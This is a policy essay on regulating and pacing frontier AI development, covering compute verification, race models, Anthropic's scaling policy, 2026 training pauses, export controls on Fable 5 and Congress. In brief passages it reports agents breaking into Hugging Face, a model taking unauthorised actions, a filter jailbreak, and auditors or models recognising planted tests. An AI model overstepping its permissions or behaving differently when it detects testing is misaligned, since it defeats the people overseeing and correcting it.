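Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. At first, a secret rival could do little with the 16 chips they would allow. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them working at 40% of that speed would complete about 2 × 10^23 in a year, a fifth of the compute at which the ban begins. But if algorithms became 27 times as efficient, the same 16 chips could match a run that takes about 5 × 10^24 operations today. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24.

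A hidden project that stole a model would not have to train its own. Chan and colleagues expect that a frontier developer's computers could do the work of millions of researchers. If so, a thousandth of those computers could do the work of thousands, about as many as such a company employs today.

Those automated researchers could make real progress in a small secret project if clever research can make up for scarce compute, which is still disputed. If it can't, the project would have thousands of researchers but almost no compute to test their ideas. The AI Futures Project takes the danger seriously enough to want early measures against "dark compute", meaning chips outside the reach of an international agreement.

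The aim of the regulation matters too. If governments only slow the takeoff, a small unsupervised project has to catch up with supervised developers who are still advancing. But even a slow project will eventually overtake everyone else if governments stop development altogether.

### How much AI could help inspectors

AI could do some of the inspecting. The AI Futures Project points out that people can shut down an AI auditor and wipe its memory afterwards, which would help protect trade secrets. A company could let the auditor read all its code and messages, and outsiders would receive only the verdict.

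Experience so far is less encouraging. Mother Jones reports that the three people who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned in their report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

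This evidence is about the models of mid-2026. An AGI would by definition judge such material about as well as skilled people do, so the analysis should improve. The amount to inspect would also grow, because automated researchers write code and messages far faster than human inspectors can read them. Inspectors may therefore have to use AI.

Inspectors would also need a reason to trust an AI auditor. An auditor built on the developer's own model might share the flaws it is meant to find, while an older or rival model might be too weak to detect them. Inspectors could measure an auditor's reliability by planting violations in a company's records and counting how many it reports. This would work less well if the auditor could recognise the planted cases, as Astra can often recognise a test.

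## What the most safety-minded developers have reason to do

Until there is a law that inspectors can enforce, each developer decides for itself how fast to go. A developer that thinks its next model may be dangerous can stop, but its rivals will probably carry on, and a less careful company may then build the first superhuman system. Stopping could therefore make a disaster more likely. But any company can use this argument to justify carrying on, including one that wrongly believes it is more careful than its rivals.

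### When stopping alone helps

An example with invented numbers shows what the decision depends on. Suppose the leading developer believes its own superhuman AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and that six more months of safety work would cut this to 5%. Its nearest rival is less careful, so the chance of disaster is 30% if the rival gets there first. For simplicity, assume the leader is certain to get there first at full speed and that only the first superhuman system matters.

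If the leader takes the six months, the rival has some chance p of overtaking it. The total chance of disaster is then

5% × (1 − p) + 30% × p = 5% + 25% × p

The chance of disaster at full speed is 10%, so delaying alone lowers it only if p is below 20%. If p is 40%, the delay raises it to 15%.

The threshold depends heavily on what the leader believes about its rival. A leader that put the rival's risk at 15% could accept up to a 50% chance of being overtaken, but one that put it at 60% could accept only about 9%. Developers know less about their rivals' safeguards than about their own, and a low opinion of a rival gives them a reason to keep going. OpenAI complained in November 2026 that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers work to comparable standards.

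A rule that made both companies pause for the same six months would keep the leader ahead and cut the chance of disaster to 5%. Even if the rival overtook the leader, it would also have had six more months for safety work. If that halved the rival's risk to 15%, the rule would still reduce the overall risk as long as the chance of the leader being overtaken stayed below 50%. A leader can therefore sincerely ask for a law that makes both companies pause, even if it refuses to pause alone.

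This reasoning depends on the assumption that only the first system matters. Suppose instead that the rival eventually builds its system whoever comes first, and that this system remains just as dangerous. If the two risks are independent, the total chance of disaster is 37% when the leader goes at full speed and 33.5% when it delays, so delaying helps even if the rival is certain to overtake it. The case for staying ahead therefore needs a reason to think that a careful leader would make its rivals' systems less dangerous. Amodei's reason is that well-built AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

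### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race mathematically. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

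A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety. If there are n teams and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own, each one chooses

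s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when they are more hostile. They take more when μ is high, because differences in ability then matter more than the speed they could gain by cutting corners.

The table applies the paper's formulas to a case with full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
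|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because then only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, disaster is least likely when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. When every team's capability is known, a leader with a close rival takes fewer precautions in order to stay in front. The leader's level of safety equals its lead in capability over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1.

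This is awkward for a regulator, because published test scores and OpenAI's perplexity figures show rivals how close they are to one another. But the model only covers information about capability. Information about a rival's precautions could have the opposite effect, because a developer that knows its rival is being careful can be careful itself with less risk of falling behind. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

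The model has no regulator, but a reader suggested adding one in a discussion of *AI arms race* on the forum LessWrong. In the simplest version, with two teams, μ = 1, full enmity and no information, each team takes half of the possible precautions. Because both cut corners equally, neither gains an advantage and each wins half the time, but the chance of disaster is 50%. A regulator that forced both to take full precautions would remove the risk of disaster without changing either team's chance of winning.

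In practice, precautions do not always slow development. Another reader in the same discussion argued that developers need some kinds of safety for their AI to work well. The model also assumes that every team knows how much risk it is taking, but real developers disagree about this. Its percentages are therefore only illustrative. Its finding that close and hostile competition discourages precautions is more reliable.

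Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, thinks people may overestimate how hard it is to escape such a race. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he imagines two countries that could build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the other country rushes, you have a strong reason to rush too. If it holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which may well outweigh the extra influence you would gain by winning.

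Game theorists call this a stag hunt, because each side wants to hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, good evidence that rivals are holding back can be enough to make a company or country hold back too. But Carlsmith points out that someone who does not believe in the danger may rush anyway. One such company near the frontier could ruin a voluntary arrangement, which is a strong argument for a law. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic overall, but he is more optimistic about regulation within one country, since governments exist partly to solve problems of this kind.

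### Whether AGI changes the choice

A leading developer can also slow down without losing its place, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". If it is six weeks ahead, it can spend up to six weeks on safety before its nearest rival catches up.

AGI could make those six weeks more valuable. Once AI can do research, the leader could put the equivalent of thousands or even millions of researchers to work on safety. The gap in ability might also widen. In Chan and colleagues' example of an accelerating takeoff, a six-week lead makes the leader's software about a quarter more efficient at the start, but more than four times as efficient by the end.

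But a leader that pauses has only six weeks before its rival reaches the same point, however wide the gap between them. Some of the work may take longer, especially if people have to understand the results before acting on them. The leader would also have to trust its automated researchers, although whether they can be trusted is part of what it needs to find out.

AGI also makes losing the race worse. If the winner could turn a small lead into lasting military or economic power, its rivals would fear its success more. In the race model, this means greater enmity between the teams (e). If AGI doubled both this enmity and the leader's margin, the leader would take the same precautions as before. Whether the leader became more or less cautious would depend on whether its margin or the enmity grew faster.

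A developer can use its lead only once, so it also has to decide when to use it. The AI Futures Project considers extra time most useful late in the takeoff, which is a reason to save the lead until then. But the developer has reason to work on security early, because a rival could erase the lead immediately by stealing its best model.

How much a leading developer gains from regulation depends on the rule. Suppose it is three months ahead of its closest rival. If every company has to wait 75 days after each new model, the leader stays about three months ahead. If the law instead caps capability, the leader reaches the cap first and has to stop, and a six-month cap would let the rival catch up. A developer that cared only about safety might accept that, since both companies would have more time for safety work. One that also wanted to stay ahead would prefer the waiting period. A company's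 general support for regulation is therefore weak evidence of which rules it would accept.

Another argument is that regulation slows the most careful companies most. An honest company may read a vague requirement strictly, report its own incidents and hold a model back when in doubt, while a careless one does the minimum or games its risk reports.

In the worked example, suppose the rival has a 40% chance of overtaking the leader if the leader obeys the rule and the rival cheats, but no chance if both obey. The rule then reduces the total risk only if the rival is more likely than not to obey. The objection is therefore strongest against rules that rely on a company's description of its own work, and weaker against a compute limit that inspectors can check by examining the machines. On the other hand, a careful company already pays for testing and safeguards, so a law requiring them adds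 more to its rivals' costs than to its own.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The commitment applied regardless of what Anthropic's rivals did.

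Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also moved slowly. Some safeguards in the old policy might be impossible for one company to achieve, and Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting models against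 the most capable state attackers was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), promises a delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost or that double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can already make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

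In the worked example, delay is worthwhile in these two situations, because the rival is unlikely to overtake or its AI would not be very dangerous if it did. The policy does not firmly commit Anthropic to delaying in a close race against a careless rival, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. A close race is also the most likely case. Amodei says leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that nobody else was close.

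Even if the reasoning is sound, the change makes Anthropic's promise harder for rivals to rely on, because it now depends on Anthropic's private judgement of its own lead. This matters in a stag hunt, where a developer holds back because it expects the others to. The old promise may also have been weaker than it looked. An Anthropic insider who pushed for the change wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The insider also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

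Amodei has since written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz says Amodei does not explain how he would find this out in time.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to support pacing. This fits the worked example, because people who would not want their own company to stop alone can still ask for something that binds every company. The letter also shows each company that people at its rivals share the concern. But signing it required nothing of the employees' companies, since a request to a government does not commit an employer to slow down.

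OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work that summer. Anthropic was the second leading developer, after OpenAI, to disclose a temporary training pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, which it reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

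Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that Anthropic reassigned teams during the pause and that each had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work, though Anthropic wrote that account itself. Axios also stresses that neither company was stopping development and that the industry had settled on the milder word "pacing".

In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. OpenAI says this came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure, so outsiders cannot tell how much the pause set it back. It cites the pause as a reason for shared standards, so that cautious companies are not at a disadvantage.

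Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run is a better test of whether a developer will slow down by choice, since Amodei says no incident or suspected incident prompted it. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

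Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial in such a close race. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would be nearly half of its lead. Anthropic probably loses less than this because smaller-scale research continues. The benefit to the world also looks small, since one company can do little to slow a field when others carry on. Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The security work may matter more than the days gained, because it makes Anthropic's models harder to steal.

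Rivals did not wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four frontier models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November.

The number of security issues does not show how serious they were, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic would have needed some of the six-week delay anyway, for instance to finish the new clusters. Embedded evaluators could check this, and METR now has the kind of access required.

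Anthropic announced the delay shortly after its shares began trading. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares jumped after the announcement, and The Straits Times put the rise at about 8% in early trading. This suggests that a short delay need not alarm shareholders, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of how they would react to a delay of a year.

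### The "race to the top"

Anthropic justifies competing at all by arguing that a careful company can improve the whole industry from the inside. It tries to show that a safety practice is workable, and competition for staff and customers then pushes other developers to adopt it. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", by which he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When recruits tell him that they chose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

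There is some evidence that this works. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic releasing its own in 2023. GovAI agrees that these frameworks influenced the AI laws of California, New York and the European Union. Altman quickly matched Amodei's promise about embedded evaluators, although OpenAI then gave its assessors access on much tighter terms.

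Rivals have copied published frameworks and filters against dangerous requests, which take a company relatively little time. Slowing down is different because it uses up a developer's lead. A rival that copies the delay gives up the advantage it would have gained by continuing, and recruits' preferences may not outweigh that loss. Anthropic acknowledges this in its policy, which separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

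Amodei admits that the strategy involves a tension, because Anthropic has more influence over other companies if it leads, but a strong leader also speeds up the field. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and he believes its record supports the strategy overall. Mowshowitz is less convinced. He argues that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that the "top" it aims for is still far from safe enough. He notes that even Amodei thinks the strategy works to some extent from second place, which weakens the case for leading.

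A more basic objection is that Anthropic makes building AI look respectable. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are genuinely worried but argues that if they build AI, everyone else will feel free to build it too. This is hard to test because nobody can observe what the industry would have done without Anthropic. The objection would be somewhat weaker if Anthropic's support helped pass a law that slowed everyone.

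### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies influence a regulator enough to make it serve their interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti, a technology editor with long experience of corporate spin, thought Clark and Amodei meant what they said. When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Sacks called the plan an attempt to form a cartel. He also denied that METR was independent, citing its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

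Townhall's opinion piece *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives a fuller version of the charge. It argues that a large company can afford audits that a start-up cannot, and that an approval process based on model size would protect the companies already at the top. It cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former US airline regulator, which approved no new major carrier in 40 years. It also objects that Amodei wanted the government to help competitors discuss how fast each should move, since such talks could otherwise break antitrust law. It complains that his essay ignored product liability, under which Anthropic would pay more as its models did more harm.

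Amodei's later proposal partly addresses this concern. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that new rules should not weaken existing liability, that following them should not protect a company from being sued, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. A company that wanted only to shield itself would have little reason to ask for these terms. The proposal would also spare most start-ups because it focuses on frontier companies, but a start-up that tried to catch up would eventually face the same requirements, with less money to pay for them.

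The antitrust problem is harder to remove. An agreement among companies to develop products more slowly could protect their profits as well as the public. This risk would be greater if the companies negotiated the pace among themselves than if a legislature set it.

Anthropic's share listing strengthened these suspicions. Amodei published his September essay while the company was preparing to go public. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reports that Altman called this an "ill-advised moment to go public" and said OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, although OpenAI had already said it was unlikely to be ready before 2027. Anthropic went ahead in November. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, puts the company's value at about $1.5 trillion and argues that tighter rules would hurt competitors whose models are open-weight, meaning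 anyone can download and run them, unlike Anthropic's closed models.

Anthropic's finances also give it a reason not to slow down. *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public* (Scherer, 2026) reports that the company's filings list nearly $900 billion in spending commitments, most of which extend into the 2030s. Anthropic needs rapidly growing revenue to meet them, and a long halt would put that revenue at risk. The company also doesn't seem confident that regulation will favour it. *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* (Bonifacic, 2026) interprets the listing papers as those of a company rightly worried about its regulatory future.

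A company that proposes a rule can be both sincere and self-interested, and a good rule may benefit the company that proposes it. In the worked example, the leader gains from a rule that binds both companies, and so does everyone else. A law is better judged by its details than by its supporters' motives. A law written to protect the leaders would probably let them choose their inspectors and would impose requirements that only a very large company could meet. One written to slow the takeoff would restrict the leaders' own research at least as much as anyone else's. By that standard, a mandatory 60-to-90-day wait would be a real burden on Anthropic, while the 10^25 threshold in the sample legislation that critics attribute to it would burden smaller developers.

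According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. This problem would remain even if every developer had good motives.

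## Whether governments have the power and the will

Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argued in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* that governments would act too late to stop AGI. They described a future "AGI Sputnik moment", named after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, when some achievement would convince the public and policymakers that useful human-level AI was close. Before then, they argued, governments would not restrict AI, because it was too useful and nobody could say where ordinary AI ended and early AGI began. Afterwards, some countries might ban AGI, but others would press ahead for the benefits, and the technology would advance faster than diplomats could negotiate. However, they thought that if severe technical obstacles held up progress after the Sputnik moment, there might be time for something like the treaties on nuclear weapons.

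Goertzel and Pitt were trying to build an AGI themselves, and they recommended developing it sooner. Parts of their argument have still held up. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it is to say what counts as AGI, and no treaty limits its development. But they thought that monitoring AGI development would be next to impossible, whereas frontier models turned out to need data centres that outsiders can easily see. They also found it "remote and absurd" that a modern government would hold back AI already in use, which the US government did in a single evening in June 2026.

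Slow diplomacy matters less for a country that can start regulating alone. The United States is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it could slow the leading developers under its own law before any treaty existed.

### Which existing powers reach inside a company

Much of a takeoff could happen inside the developers, so a law that covers only sales would miss it.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer has to test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and make them restrict or withdraw a model. But the duties apply to models that a developer puts on the European market, and the Act exempts research before that point. A company that planned to sell a model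 would have to consider the risks while training it, but one that kept its newest model for its own research could probably stay outside the Act.

The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president give priority to orders needed for national defence and collect information from industry. In 2023 a Biden executive order used the Act to make developers report AI training runs above 10^26 operations, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress wrote the Act to get things produced, so using it to stop a training run would be legally untested.

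California, New York and Illinois have passed what Amodei describes as transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. California's law also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models used internally. The state can learn something about how a company uses an unreleased model, but it cannot make the company wait before using it.

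The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would add federal reporting requirements. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, developers would have to send the Commerce Department confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use and report critical incidents within 72 hours. These requirements too would inform the government without slowing developers down.

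### How export law took Claude Fable 5 offline

Export control is the power that the US government has used against a frontier model. The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive technology abroad. Releasing such technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. Commerce can impose the requirement on a single company immediately by private letter, and has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

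According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, with filters against dangerous requests. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for all customers within hours. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

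The government and Anthropic disagreed about what had prompted the letter. David Sacks, describing the government's position, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's filters that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identifies the partner as Amazon. Anthropic said the only method it had seen was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

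On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had pledged to address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. At the government's request, OpenAI meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved.

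So a government can act fast enough even for a short takeoff, at least against one company. But the order was poorly suited to slowing a takeoff, because it took the models away from customers while Anthropic's American staff could still use them for research. The AI Futures Project's temporary halt would stop the research and let sales continue.

Export law might do more if it covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Rozenshtein thinks weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. Controlling them would restrict the many foreign researchers who work at American developers. This restriction would matter less as AI took over their work, since a company could presumably continue with American staff and automated researchers.

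The legal basis for controlling access is also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from countries such as China and Russia, yet restricted access for foreigners from every country. Export law covers the release of technology, but someone who uses Fable sees only its answers, not its weights or code. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could argue that a rival with enough answers can train a copy of the model. But the rules allow companies to give foreigners in the United States machine-readable software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

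A lawsuit filed on 23 June raised some of these objections. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such access.

### The White House Accord

The letter departed sharply from the administration's policy. Earlier that month, Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of frontier models. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the Fable decision, notes that the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

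The administration returned to the voluntary approach on 29 September, when Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The vice president praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

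Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding agreements with companies over foreign investment notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. They use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly.

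The companies have since told officials, on 3 December, that they would form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year, but a company could meet all these dates without slowing its research.

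### What the Hugging Face attack changed

People who expect regulation to come in time often rely on a warning shot, an incident alarming enough to make governments act. The best test of this idea so far is the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The attack clearly moved opinion in Washington. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, thinks nothing did more to build support in Congress than the attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned in September that AI could kill everyone. Democratic committee leaders in the House asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day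 clock* (Stan 2026) reports that the force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is also investigating several AI companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) connects this to the attack, but Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack.

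None of this had produced a binding federal rule on training or internal use by early December, almost five months after the attack. The last stages of the takeoff in Chan and colleagues' example take less time than that. If a government received a warning during those stages and responded as slowly as Washington did, the takeoff would end before it had a binding rule.

The contrast with Fable counts against the idea that worse incidents bring stricter rules. The administration issued a binding order over a disputed report of a jailbreak that nobody showed had caused harm, but it asked for voluntary controls after about 700 agents carried out a real break-in. One likely reason is that officials could use export law to keep a dangerous ability from foreigners, but had no comparable tool for an accident during an American company's internal tests. The administration's poor relations with Anthropic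 may be another reason.

Wiblin guesses that winning over Trump, or enough of Congress to overrule him, would take another demonstration at least as shocking. It might be an attack that interrupts services people use every day, or an AI that its developer cannot fully shut down.

### The new Congress and the veto

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026, and the new members take their seats in January. Wiblin counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democrats in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. If all the Democratic senators supported a bill, they would still need four Republican votes.

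Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I'll become Mr. Veto", though he added that "at some point we'll probably make deals". Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, eleven Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans would have to join them. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, since Republicans such as Josh Hawley have led some efforts to regulate AI, but he doubts that strong rules could survive a veto at today's level of concern.

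Democrats also disagree among themselves about what to pass. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, their proposals range from federal safety standards to a charter like the one a bank needs. The article predicts more oversight, but says many bills may not become law before the 2028 election.

Congress could get around the veto by attaching AI rules to the annual defence bill, which a president finds hard to reject, or by passing a rule that already has wide support. Wiblin suggests requiring companies to protect their models against theft by China before they train more powerful ones. Both parties dislike the theft, and the rule would delay any developer that could not meet the standard, even if nobody described it as a slowdown.

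Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature. From January, Democratic committee chairs can require company staff to say under oath which models they are training, how much compute they use, and what their unpublished safety tests found. These are among the facts governments lack when they try to estimate how fast a takeoff would be.

Public opinion favours regulating AI, but it is less clear that voters want regulation intended to slow it. Wiblin cites polls in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He also reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly, against 2% who say too slowly. He does not quote the questions in full, and their wording matters because someone may want to keep safety rules that happen to slow AI without wanting a law whose purpose is delay. The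 figures also do not show how much people care. Wiblin ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the issues behind the voter backlash in November.

Some of the anger was about data centres and their effect on electricity bills. Mint's *US midterms 2026* (2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, had called for a pause on new data centre projects until the state adopted tougher rules. A national pause would probably be vetoed, according to an investment strategist quoted in The National's *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing' AI and data centre policies?* (2026). It would also do little to slow a takeoff that relies on software and existing chips.

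### Whether states could act first

Wiblin wants California to take big steps as a stopgap while federal legislation is stalled. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters there, so a state rule on internal use would cover much of frontier AI development, though a company could try to move the restricted work to another state.

The main threat to state laws has been federal preemption, in which Congress overrides them with a single national rule. Supporters argue that developers should not have to follow different rules in every state. The danger for anyone who wants to slow AI is that Congress could replace the state laws with something weaker. According to National Law Review, this is far less likely now because Democrats generally want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. The administration can still challenge state laws in court, and it would have more reason to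 do so if California moved from asking companies for reports to telling them when they could use their own models.

### The case for preparing now

Fist and colleagues wrote their recommendations for the Institute for Progress, which wants pacing to begin only if automated research passes a danger threshold. An unprepared government would not know where to set that threshold or how close each company was to it. Fist and colleagues also fear that a backlash would lead such a government to choose a crude measure, such as a broad ban on data centres.

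They are unsure whether pacing will be needed, so they look for measures that would be worth having even if automated research turned out to be harmless. Each measure should impose little burden or bring clear benefits in that case, apply only to work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and not put careful companies at a disadvantage. Their 23 recommendations include hiring more experts into government, developing technology to verify agreements, and helping society withstand disruption from AI. They want Congress to require incident reports, whistleblower protections, and disclosure of how companies manage the risks of automated research.

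Fist and colleagues would let companies decide whether to publish how far they have automated their research, and would rely on staff and industry bodies to encourage them. This leaves a gap, because a company near the threshold for pacing would have a good reason to stop publishing. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a June 2026 bill that Fist and colleagues describe, might partly fill it. The bill would make developers report an internal model that showed, unprompted, that it could greatly speed up or automate AI research.

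Wiblin also wants people to draft laws in advance, because he expects political will to rise suddenly after the next shock. He predicts that many legislators who know little about AI would then join the debate, and that the public might welcome damage to AI companies. The slogan would probably be "Ban superintelligence". A detailed bill that already existed would be more likely to pass in those weeks than one that experts still had to write.

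### Fear of misuse and capture

One of Fist and colleagues' conditions is that no measure should create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, and the Fable order shows why. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to loosen contract terms that barred the government from using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it had never given an American company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order when it came. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

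This does not prove the order was retaliation. Commerce lifted it after 18 days, and the administration also pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. But a company that had quarrelled with the president would have reason to fear an agency that could stop its training runs. Even a friendly arrangement gives officials a say in who may use the most capable AI. OpenAI complied with the request over GPT-5.6 but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

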